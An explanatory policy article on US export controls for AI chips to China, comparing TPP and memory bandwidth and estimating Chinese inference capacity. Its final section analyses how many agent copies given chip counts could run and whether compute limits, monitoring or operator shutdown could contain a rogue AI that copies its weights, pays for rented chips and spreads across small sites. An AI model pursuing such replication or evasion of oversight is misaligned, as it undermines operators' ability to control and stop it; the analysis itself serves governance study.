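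The rule requires a licence to send covered chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS adds up the TPP of the chips in a group and treats data centres that share work over a network as one. A data-centre operator may also need a licence for chips it already has if it starts renting them to such customers above the limit. Operators already renting above the limit had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

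The limit of 12 million TPP is low by past standards. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. According to the National Law Review's article, 12 million TPP is 758 H100s, in 95 eight-chip servers. At the 10.2 kW that IFP lists for an H200 server, they would draw about one megawatt, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts.

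The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, if the exporter reports it. A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

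The rule may not survive a legal challenge in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

### Does the H20 count?

The rule covers chips in 3A090, except HBM sold separately, along with servers containing those chips and the related software and technology. The H20 is below the 3A090 limits, and the April 2025 notice imposed a licence requirement on it without moving it into 3A090. A data centre with only H20s therefore appears to be outside the rule, however many it has, as does one with only V100s. The A100, H100, H200 and Blackwell chips are covered.

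The rule is less clear for a data centre with both kinds of chip. WilmerHale describes aggregate TPP as the sum over the "advanced chips and listed equipment" in a group, which would leave H20s out. The National Law Review's description covers all the chips in a group. Suppose a centre rents a Chinese company 400 H100s and 2,500 H20s. The H100s provide 6.3 million TPP and the H20s 5.9 million, so the total exceeds 12 million only if the H20s count. The narrower reading seems more likely, since the control applies to listed items, but these summaries don't settle it. BIS can also notify individual companies that they need a licence for specified items, as it did with the H20 in 2025.

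### What 12 million TPP leaves out

The following comparison shows how many chips of each type it takes to exceed 12 million TPP, and their combined memory and bandwidth. It illustrates the measure, not the legal status of the H20 or V100.

| Chip | Chips needed | Combined memory bandwidth (million GB/s) | Combined memory (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 223 | 1.8 | 60 |
| H100 | 758 | 2.5 | 61 |
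| H200 | 758 | 3.6 | 107 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 2,404 | 4.8 | 192 |
| V100 (32 GB) | 6,001 | 5.4 | 192 |
| H20 (96 GB) | 5,068 | 20.3 | 487 |
| H20 (141 GB) | 5,068 | 24.3 | 715 |

At the same TPP, H20s have eight times the memory bandwidth of H100s and 11 times that of B300s. They also have eight times as much memory as either.

The table has 6.7 H20s for every H100, which gives the H20s eight times the total bandwidth, but their advantage in output would be smaller. In the DeepSeek tests with many users per chip, an H100 was about three times as fast as an H20, so the H20s would together produce about 2.2 times as much as the H100s. With one user per chip, an H100 was only about 1.4 times as fast, so the H20s would produce nearly five times as much. These are rough figures from differently tuned systems, and they assume that output grows in proportion to the number of chips.

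TPP is also a poor measure of chips that are clearly covered by the rule. Three GB300 racks, with 216 chips, have 11.7 million TPP and stay just under the limit, as do 757 H200s. When each user gets 57 tokens a second, a GB300 chip produces 6.6 times as much output as an H200 in SemiAnalysis' benchmark, so the three racks would produce almost twice as much DeepSeek-R1 output as the H200s. The racks have only half the H200s' combined memory bandwidth, so their advantage comes from fast links, FP4 arithmetic and newer software.

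TPP is a better guide to training, which is usually limited by arithmetic. The 5,068 H20s have the same peak arithmetic as the 758 H100s but would probably train a large model more slowly, because work spread over more chips needs more communication. A limit meant mainly to prevent training could reasonably ignore memory. BIS says the November rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from getting around the limits on chip shipments, and does not distinguish between training and inference.

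A second limit, on combined bandwidth, would close most of the gap between the H100 and the H20. If BIS set it at 2.5 million GB/s, the bandwidth of 758 H100s, a data centre would reach its limit at 635 H20s instead of 5,068. The bandwidth limit would allow 529 H200s. It would also allow 317 B300s, but the TPP limit would cap those at 223. Exporters already report each chip's bandwidth under the January 2026 policy, so the calculation would need no new data from them, but data centres and their suppliers would have to track a second total.

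## How much capacity to run models did the rules leave within China's reach?

Chinese companies already had about a million H20s in April 2025, according to an IFP estimate. They had been able to buy these chips without a licence because the rules did not count memory bandwidth. Since then, Beijing has restricted imports more tightly than Washington has restricted exports. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s, most likely sold under US licences, were waiting in Hong Kong, while at most about 100,000 had reached Chinese internet companies. Chinese firms also bought Huawei accelerators and rented advanced chips abroad. Nobody seems to have published how many they rented.

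### H20s delivered before April 2025

The figure of a million H20s is an outside estimate by IFP, which opposed the sales. IFP also wrote that a pending order of about 1.3 million chips would more than double the stock, so it evidently thought the stock was below 1.3 million.

How much capacity a million H20s represent depends on what one counts.

| Measure | H100s equal to a million H20s |
|---|---|
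| Peak arithmetic speed, as in TPP | 150,000 |
| Output of DeepSeek models, many users per chip | 330,000 |
| Output of DeepSeek models, one user per chip | 700,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 million |

The two middle rows use the rough speed ratios from the DeepSeek tests.

The pending order, from the Chinese internet companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, was worth more than $16 billion, or about $12,300 a chip. IFP still described it as pending in April 2025, when the licence requirement took effect, so most of those chips probably never shipped under that order.

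Nvidia then promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s after the US government agreed to license the chip that summer, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. The promise may overlap with the earlier order, so adding the two numbers could count some chips twice. Beijing told companies to stop buying the chips, citing security concerns, and Nvidia halted production. The Decoder's summary describes all 700,000 chips as idle, but the article itself mentions only thousands of finished pieces of silicon at Amkor, which packages chips for Nvidia.

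Chinese customs officers later began checking shipments at major ports specifically for H20s, according to Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import*. None of this affected the chips already in Chinese data centres. In August 2026, Ant Group's engineers still called the H20 widely deployed.

### H200s with US approval

Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales opened a second route, through licences. Nvidia hoped to send 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock by mid-February 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), but Beijing had not yet approved any purchases.

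BIS approved far more than that. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, an Associated Press story, gives figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and AMD MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon says all four companies have ties to the Chinese military. The US government cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, according to Financial Express (2026).

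Few of these chips reached the Chinese mainland. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story carried by CNA and based on unnamed sources, reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips by November. If "several" means three to all ten companies, the total is 30,000 to 100,000 chips.

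The same story puts the stock in Hong Kong at about 600,000 H200s. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes. A chip that arrived there lawfully therefore already has its US licence but still needs Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Mainland prices also reflect Beijing's restrictions. At the end of October, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

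Nvidia's accounts don't obviously fit a stockpile of that size. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At the H20's price of $12,300, which is surely too low for an H200, $2.4 billion would buy 195,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $7.4 billion. Nvidia may have recorded the other sales in earlier quarters or may still own some of the chips, or the two people who gave Reuters the stockpile figure may have overstated it. The $2.4 billion may also include some H20s, since Nvidia gave no breakdown by model.

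On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes, and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Her statement came a day after BIS filed its rule on rented chips and a week after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, left over an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities were investigating for possible smuggling. The halt to new shipments does not remove chips that buyers already own in Hong Kong.

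Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. A week later the company announced stricter controls, including a requirement that some cloud companies outside the United States use a tool to verify where their chips are. It also said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips could go to "countries of concern" and how many, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*. Neither that report nor CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* mentions a restart of H200 shipments.

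### Workstation cards

Chinese companies have also ordered Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a card for powerful desktop computers that they can buy without a US licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million, mainly for inference, at about $11,400 each, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Total orders from China exceed 6 million.

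Nvidia can't fill the Chinese orders. One source told Reuters that partners might receive only 5 to 10% of what they had asked for, and another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million cards worldwide in 2027. If the 5 to 10% applies to all the Chinese orders, China would get 300,000 to 600,000 cards, starting in the first quarter of 2027. Each has 84 GB of graphics memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. Together the cards would have a quarter to half of the memory capacity of a million H20s, but a smaller share of the bandwidth, because graphics memory is slower than HBM.

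The orders also show how scarce computing power has become in China. When Nvidia launched the similarly powerful RTX 6000D in 2025, Chinese companies thought it was too expensive and hoped for something better. Beijing then told ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel their orders, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. Nvidia has since discontinued the card, and its price in China has doubled.

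### Rented and smuggled chips

Until the November 2026 rule, companies in Singapore and several other countries could buy advanced Nvidia chips without a US licence and rent them to Chinese customers. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* attributes the growth of this business to the 18 months the Trump administration took to replace the AI Diffusion Rule after deciding not to enforce it.

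There seems to be no published total for this rented capacity, though Chinese companies clearly value it. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The article also describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Nobody can tell from the weights where the chips were or who owned them, so the patterns are consistent with legal rental abroad as well as with smuggling. The patterns are also evidence about training, so they are of little use for estimating how many rented chips run finished models.

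Smuggling is probably a smaller source, though it is hard to measure. The Financial Times reported that sellers in China sold at least $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in the three months from May 2025. Reuters' figures imply that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in October 2025, and at that price $1 billion would buy roughly 27,000 H200s.

### Chinese-made chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C was the most advanced Chinese accelerator when IFP surveyed the alternatives to the H20 in April 2025. IFP cited reports that the chip reaches about 60% of the H100's inference performance. Sources usually put its memory bandwidth at about 3.2 TB/s, slightly below the H100's and a fifth below the 96 GB H20's.

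Huawei's supply of 910Cs also depended on foreign parts. IFP reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million chip dies from Taiwan's TSMC, in violation of US rules. Plans to restrict HBM leaked almost six months before BIS acted in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. IFP estimated that these stocks would be enough for around a million 910Cs, after which Huawei might have to use older technology.

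If both estimates are right, a million 910Cs would match about 600,000 H100s at inference, near the top of the range for a million H20s. But the 60% figure comes without details of the test, and the H20's own ratio to the H100 varies by a factor of two depending on how many users each chip serves. Huawei has since gained market share, so it may have found more parts than IFP expected.

### Where the capacity came from

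The table sorts these sources by what made the chips available. Bandwidth is the number of chips multiplied by the bandwidth of each.

| Source | Chips | Combined memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | What made it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s in China by April 2025 | about 1 million | 4.0 | Rules that left out memory bandwidth |
| H200s in mainland China, November 2026 | 30,000 to 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.5 | US licences and Chinese import approvals |
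| H200s in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | 2.9 | US licences, but not yet Chinese approvals |
| Smuggled chips, three months of 2025 | about 27,000, if all were H200s | 0.1 | Illegal sales |
| Huawei 910C | up to about 1 million | 3.2 | Stockpiled parts and purchases through shell companies |
| RTX PRO 5500, from 2027 | 300,000 to 600,000 | unknown | Looser limits for chips not sold for data centres |
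| Chips rented abroad | unknown | unknown | Rules that restricted shipments but not clearly rental |

H20s account for around nine-tenths of the memory bandwidth of the American chips that can be counted in mainland China. The count leaves out the A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought before BIS restricted them. Like the H20, the A800 and H800 stayed on sale because of what the rules measured.

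Only part of the H20s' capacity is the result of leaving bandwidth out of the 2023 rules. If BIS had capped it, Nvidia would probably have designed a chip with slower memory for China, and Chinese companies would have bought that instead. They would have lost the H20s' extra speed, not the capacity of the whole million chips.

If Beijing admitted the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, licences would have supplied more capacity than the gap in the measure did. Together, those chips have four times the arithmetic speed of the million H20s and about 70% of their memory bandwidth. When serving many users, an H200 runs DeepSeek's models at least three times as fast as an H20, so the 600,000 could do the work of about 1.8 million H20s.

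### Should export rules restrict inference chips?

IFP argues that they should, because developers now need inference to build models as well as to serve customers. Developers run existing models to write synthetic data, which is text for training other models. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is trained to favour the approaches that succeed. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 can give better answers when they use more computing power per answer. On this view, a chip that is poor at training can still help a company produce its next model.

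The measurements support much of this, since H20s run models as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro at useful speeds. But the H20's 20% lead over the H100, which IFP claims, doesn't apply to generating synthetic data. A developer would generate that text in large batches because nobody is waiting to read it, and at large batch sizes the H20 is only about a third as fast as an H100.

IFP also said the $16 billion order was over six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest computing cluster, but that comparison is based on the number of chips. By arithmetic speed, the order's 1.3 million H20s equal about 195,000 H100s, roughly the size of one Colossus if that cluster consisted of H100s. For inference with many users, they would equal about 430,000 H100s. The order was large on either measure, but not six times the size of Colossus.

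Another argument against selling H20s to China was that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 used production capacity that could have gone to H100s or B200s for American buyers. BIS later addressed this concern in a licence condition for the H200. The argument is weaker for chips Nvidia has already built, such as the finished H20s that Beijing's order left without buyers.

Huang and his allies reply that export limits hand the Chinese market to Huawei and other rivals. Huang has said the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Similarly, US officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200 while withholding Blackwell chips could slow China's push for chip independence and preserve the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs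 BIS, said in January 2026 that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The best evidence for this position is that Chinese companies have put more effort into their own accelerators since 2022 and Huawei's sales have grown. How much of this the US controls caused is unclear, because Beijing wanted domestic chips anyway. Beijing told companies to stop buying H20s after Washington had agreed to license them, and it later held back the H200s. Sales can keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia only if Beijing lets them buy the chips.

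Supporters of sales could answer that Beijing restricts Nvidia's chips because it, too, expects them to create dependence. Chinese companies still want the chips, and have ordered over 6 million workstation cards and paid three times the previous year's price for H200 servers. But this demand also supports IFP's argument, because it suggests that Chinese chips still can't meet these companies' needs and that any Nvidia chip that arrives adds capacity they would otherwise lack.

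Under US regulations, the government can find a control ineffective if buyers can get a comparable product from a non-US source in sufficient quantities. IFP argued in 2025 that the 910C fails this test because Huawei can't make enough. Prices in October 2026 suggest that supply was still short 18 months later, though Beijing's limits on imports also push prices up.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many good inference chips Huawei and other Chinese companies can make. If they can make plenty, a ban on chips like the H20 mostly costs Nvidia sales. Otherwise, it reduces the number of models Chinese companies can run, at least until domestic production catches up.

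According to a report in The Information cited by CNA, Chinese officials told companies in 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. This suggests that Beijing thinks Chinese chips are good enough to run models but not yet to train them, although it may also want to guarantee Huawei a market. If that judgement is right, restricting chips that are good only at inference would achieve less now than in early 2025, and the H200, which can do both, matters more.

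## How many copies of a frontier model could such chips run, and could limits on them hold back a rogue AI?

A thousand H20s could keep about 2,200 copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro working as coding agents, or 16,000 if we ignore the work of reading prompts. Limits on chips could therefore cap how many copies a rogue AI (one that acts against its operators' wishes) could run. US export rules are a poor tool for this because they govern sales to particular countries, their published thresholds don't cover the H20 or the V100, and they don't limit what runs on chips inside the United States.

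### Copies on 16 chips and on 1,000

A copy here is one continuous stream of tokens that the model writes for a single task. Many copies can share one set of weights, but each needs its own KV cache. The number of copies means little without the speed of each one, because the same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones.

In Ant Group's tests, sixteen 141 GB H20s ran 256 streams at about 37 tokens a second each, with 4,096 tokens of context per stream. With a million tokens of context, they ran 32 streams at about 53 tokens a second each. The next table scales similar LMSYS results up to 1,000 chips, assuming that output grows in proportion to the number of 16-chip groups. It excludes the chips that process prompts.

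| Context per stream (tokens) | Streams on 16 H20s | Speed of each stream (tokens/s) | Streams on 1,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 512 | 24 | 32,000 |
| 4K | 256 | 37 | 16,000 |
| 4K | 16 | 77 | 1,000 |
| 128K | 256 | 32 | 16,000 |
| 256K | 128 | 43 | 8,000 |
| 1M | 32 | 53 | 2,000 |
| 4K to 1M, one stream per server | 2 | 183 to 271 | 125 |

Context length barely affects the number of streams up to 128K tokens, after which each doubling halves it. Running each stream faster sharply reduces the number of streams at any context length. At 4K tokens, raising the speed of each stream from 37 to 50 tokens a second halves the number to 8,000, and raising it from 50 to 77 cuts the number by another factor of eight.

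The number of copies also depends on software. In an early version of Ant Group's 32-chip system, each chip could hold one conversation of a million tokens and generated 27 tokens a second. On the same hardware, the final version held four such conversations per chip and generated 177 tokens a second in total. Closed models of unknown size could give quite different numbers from V4-Pro.

### What agent work adds

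An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a code editor or a command line and reading their results. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, used by 43 developers. In the median step, the model reread 119,000 tokens from its cache, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. The median speed, including the wait for the first token, was 47 tokens a second for Claude and 34 for Codex. An H20 stream with a 128K context would be somewhat slower than either, at 32 tokens a second before counting any such wait.

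Some agent sessions are shorter. The developers in *TraceLab* used agents for their daily work, whereas *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) analysed agents solving set programming problems. It found a median of 42 model calls per session, with contexts reaching only 16,000 to 40,000 tokens. On the table's figures, contexts of either length would allow about 16,000 streams, so agent work adds load mainly through the reading of input.

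Across all the *TraceLab* sessions, the models read 2.34 billion uncached tokens and wrote 187 million, or 12.5 tokens read for every token written. The median step had a ratio of only four, but a few steps read very large amounts and raised the overall ratio. Sixteen H20s running decode with 128K contexts write about 8,300 tokens a second, so their agents would need to read about 104,000 uncached tokens a second. At the speed Ant Group measured for 128K prompts, 16 of the 96 GB H20s read 16,430 tokens a second, so the 16 chips that write would need about 100 others to read for them.

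Most of that reading repeats earlier work. When a user pauses for long enough, the provider deletes the cache, and the model must reread the whole conversation. Zhu and colleagues found that such misses caused 3.8 times as much reading as new text did. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* reports that, for a small model on an AMD accelerator, a mid-session step took about 2 seconds when it missed the cache and 0.15 seconds when it hit. An agent that never waits for a person would miss less often. With perfect caching, the ratio would fall to about three tokens read per token written.

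A different set of logs gives a higher ratio. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company that ran GLM, an open-weight model, on its own servers. The cache supplied 778 million of the 900 million prompt tokens, and the model wrote 5.06 million tokens, so it read about 24 uncached tokens for each one it wrote.

| New tokens read per token written | Basis | Streams on 1,000 H20s, 128K contexts | Share of chips that read |
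|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Writing only | 16,000 | 0% |
| 3 | *TraceLab* with perfect caching | 6,400 | 60% |
| 12.5 | *TraceLab* as recorded | 2,200 | 86% |
| 24 | GLM on a company's servers | 1,200 | 92% |
| 294 | *TraceLab* with no caching | 110 | 99% |

With million-token contexts and the recorded ratio, the cluster would run about 770 streams. All these figures are rough. Ant Group timed one prompt at a time, so a busy system might process input faster, while very short additions to a long conversation might be processed more slowly. The agents in both sets of logs also used models other than V4-Pro.

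Agents don't write all the time, so there can be more agents than streams. In *TraceLab*, the model accounted for only 41% of the time a request took, and tools for most of the rest. If the operator moved an agent's cache out of the chips' memory during long tool calls, each stream could serve up to 2.4 agents. Calls longer than a minute were 4% of all calls but took 85% of the tool time, which makes the gaps easier to use.

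### The argument for denying compute

The argument that limits on chips could hold back a rogue AI depends on four premises:

1. The system needs accelerators to run.
2. It needs many of them to do serious harm.
3. The limits cover the kinds of chip it would use.
4. The limits apply in the places where it would run.

Hardly anyone disputes that a large model needs accelerators. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) describe computing power as crucial for deploying AI as well as for developing it. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, explains that chips are easier to control than algorithms or data because anyone can copy a file, but two people can't use the same chip at once and only a few companies make the advanced ones. A system could therefore copy its own weights and still be unable to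 run them. In Ant Group's tests, the smallest workable machine for V4-Pro was a server with eight 141 GB H20s. Smaller models need much less hardware, so the premise that a model needs accelerators is weaker for them.

The number of copies a rogue AI would need is much harder to estimate. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) calls the number of simultaneous copies a key parameter for governance because it affects how much a new model can change the world on its first day. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. In a November 2024 threat model, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the AI evaluation organisation METR saw no decisive barriers to rogue AI agents multiplying to the equivalent of thousands or millions of people.

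At the ratio *TraceLab* recorded, a thousand copies of V4-Pro would take about 460 H20s, and a million would take about 460,000. A chip limit that made a million copies impossible might still allow a thousand. Some harms might need only a few copies, and no realistic limit would prevent those. Ord makes the related point that the cost of running a model at scale will not deter people who steal its weights to get good performance on a few tasks, such as acquiring information about chemical weapons.

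The choice of measure determines which chips a limit covers. Under the published US thresholds, an operator could gather any number of H20s or V100s without reaching a limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement with a threshold that would apply to these chips. Operators would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which is a TPP of 253,440. A cluster of 107 H20s would fall just under that threshold. By the calculation above, it could run about 230 agent streams of V4-Pro, or 1,700 streams that only wrote text.

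In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* introduced a second test, which covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. At most nine 141 GB H20s, or 13 of the 96 GB version, fit under this limit. The largest cluster allowed without registration therefore falls from 107 H20s to little more than one server, about the smallest machine that can hold V4-Pro. MIRI added the memory test to stop people from training models across many small sites, but it would also restrict inference.

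A limit on arithmetic speed can still hinder agents. In the *TraceLab* mix, 86% of the H20s would be reading input, the phase that depends on arithmetic, and an H100 has 6.7 times the H20's peak arithmetic speed. A rogue AI on H20s would therefore benefit much less from the chip's fast memory than a chatbot would, unless it cached its conversations very well.

Export rules fit worst with the assumption that a rogue AI would run where the limits apply. They bind sellers and some companies that rent out chips abroad, but not an American developer running a model in its own data centre, where a rogue AI might well start. Whether a person or a program directs the work on a chip also doesn't affect whether its sale was legal.

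### Would a wider agreement cover the case?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, proposes controls that go further than any export rule, because they would apply to chips wherever they are. The United States and China would lead a coalition that locates existing AI chips, tracks new ones and monitors how owners use them. Unregistered chips would then be rare, so a rogue AI would lose most of the places where it could grow.

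However, the agreement targets training. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations and let people keep using existing AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), its thresholds are also meant to exclude most household and personal use. Monitoring would first establish whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. A rogue copy of an existing model would be doing inference, the kind of work the agreement permits, so inspectors would also have to know which model was running and for whom.

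*Article VII* of the draft text from If Anyone Builds It would allow limits on the links between chips, their arithmetic speed or their memory bandwidth. These limits are again meant to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. A bandwidth limit strict enough to slow a rogue AI's writing would slow every authorised user of the same chips by as much.

### Scale, cost and visibility

Supporters of chip limits can reply that even if a limit doesn't stop every copy, keeping the number low could leave time to find the copies and shut them down. Ord's analysis gives this reply some support. If developers get better results mainly by using more computing power on each task, a hundredfold increase per task would cut the number of agents that 1,000 H20s can run from 2,200 to 22. Better software has the opposite effect. After Ant Group's improvements, a given limit on chips would have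 allowed four times as many million-token copies.

Cost is a weaker barrier. At the rents Shanghai Metals Market reported for October 2026, 1,000 H20s cost about 5.5 million yuan a month, or roughly 2,500 yuan ($375) for each of the 2,200 streams. That is far below a programmer's salary, so any system that could do useful paid work could earn enough to pay it. Ord expects the first human-level systems to cost much more if they depend on heavy inference, perhaps more than the people they could replace. In that case, cost would hold back a rogue AI for a while, along with everyone else.

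Large sites are hard to hide, but a thousand H20s would need only 125 servers, drawing at most about 1.3 megawatts. BIS has directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10 megawatts could power about 17,000 agent streams on H20s. A million streams would take up to 580 megawatts. Training benefits from having the chips in one place, but Ord points out that operators can spread inference over many locations. He concludes that data-centre monitoring, export controls and rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers will probably become less effective at controlling the spread of AI.

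Heim has drawn a different lesson from the same trend. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, he agreed that the growth of inference strengthens the case for export controls, because governments will need more computing power to compete. He also expects the line between training and deployment to blur. The two positions are compatible, because controls can reduce the total amount of AI work a country does even if they can't keep small amounts from spreading. Chip limits could therefore be much better at restraining a rogue AI's growth to millions of copies than at preventing its first thousand.

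### Dependence on operators

Most chips have an owner who pays for the electricity and can switch them off. This is probably a more useful constraint on a rogue AI than any limit on sales, because it applies to every type of chip, including H20s and V100s, in every country. In the same 2023 interview, Heim said that cloud companies know little about what their customers run, partly because they promise not to look. They do know how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours, which he thought "already gets you a long way".

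Those records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not the purpose, so a company serving a popular chatbot could have the same records as a group of agents working against their operators' wishes. Cloud companies would also have to watch for smaller customers than they do for training, since a few hundred H20s are enough to run a thousand agents. If the system runs on its developer's own servers, the constraint is only as good as the developer's internal controls.
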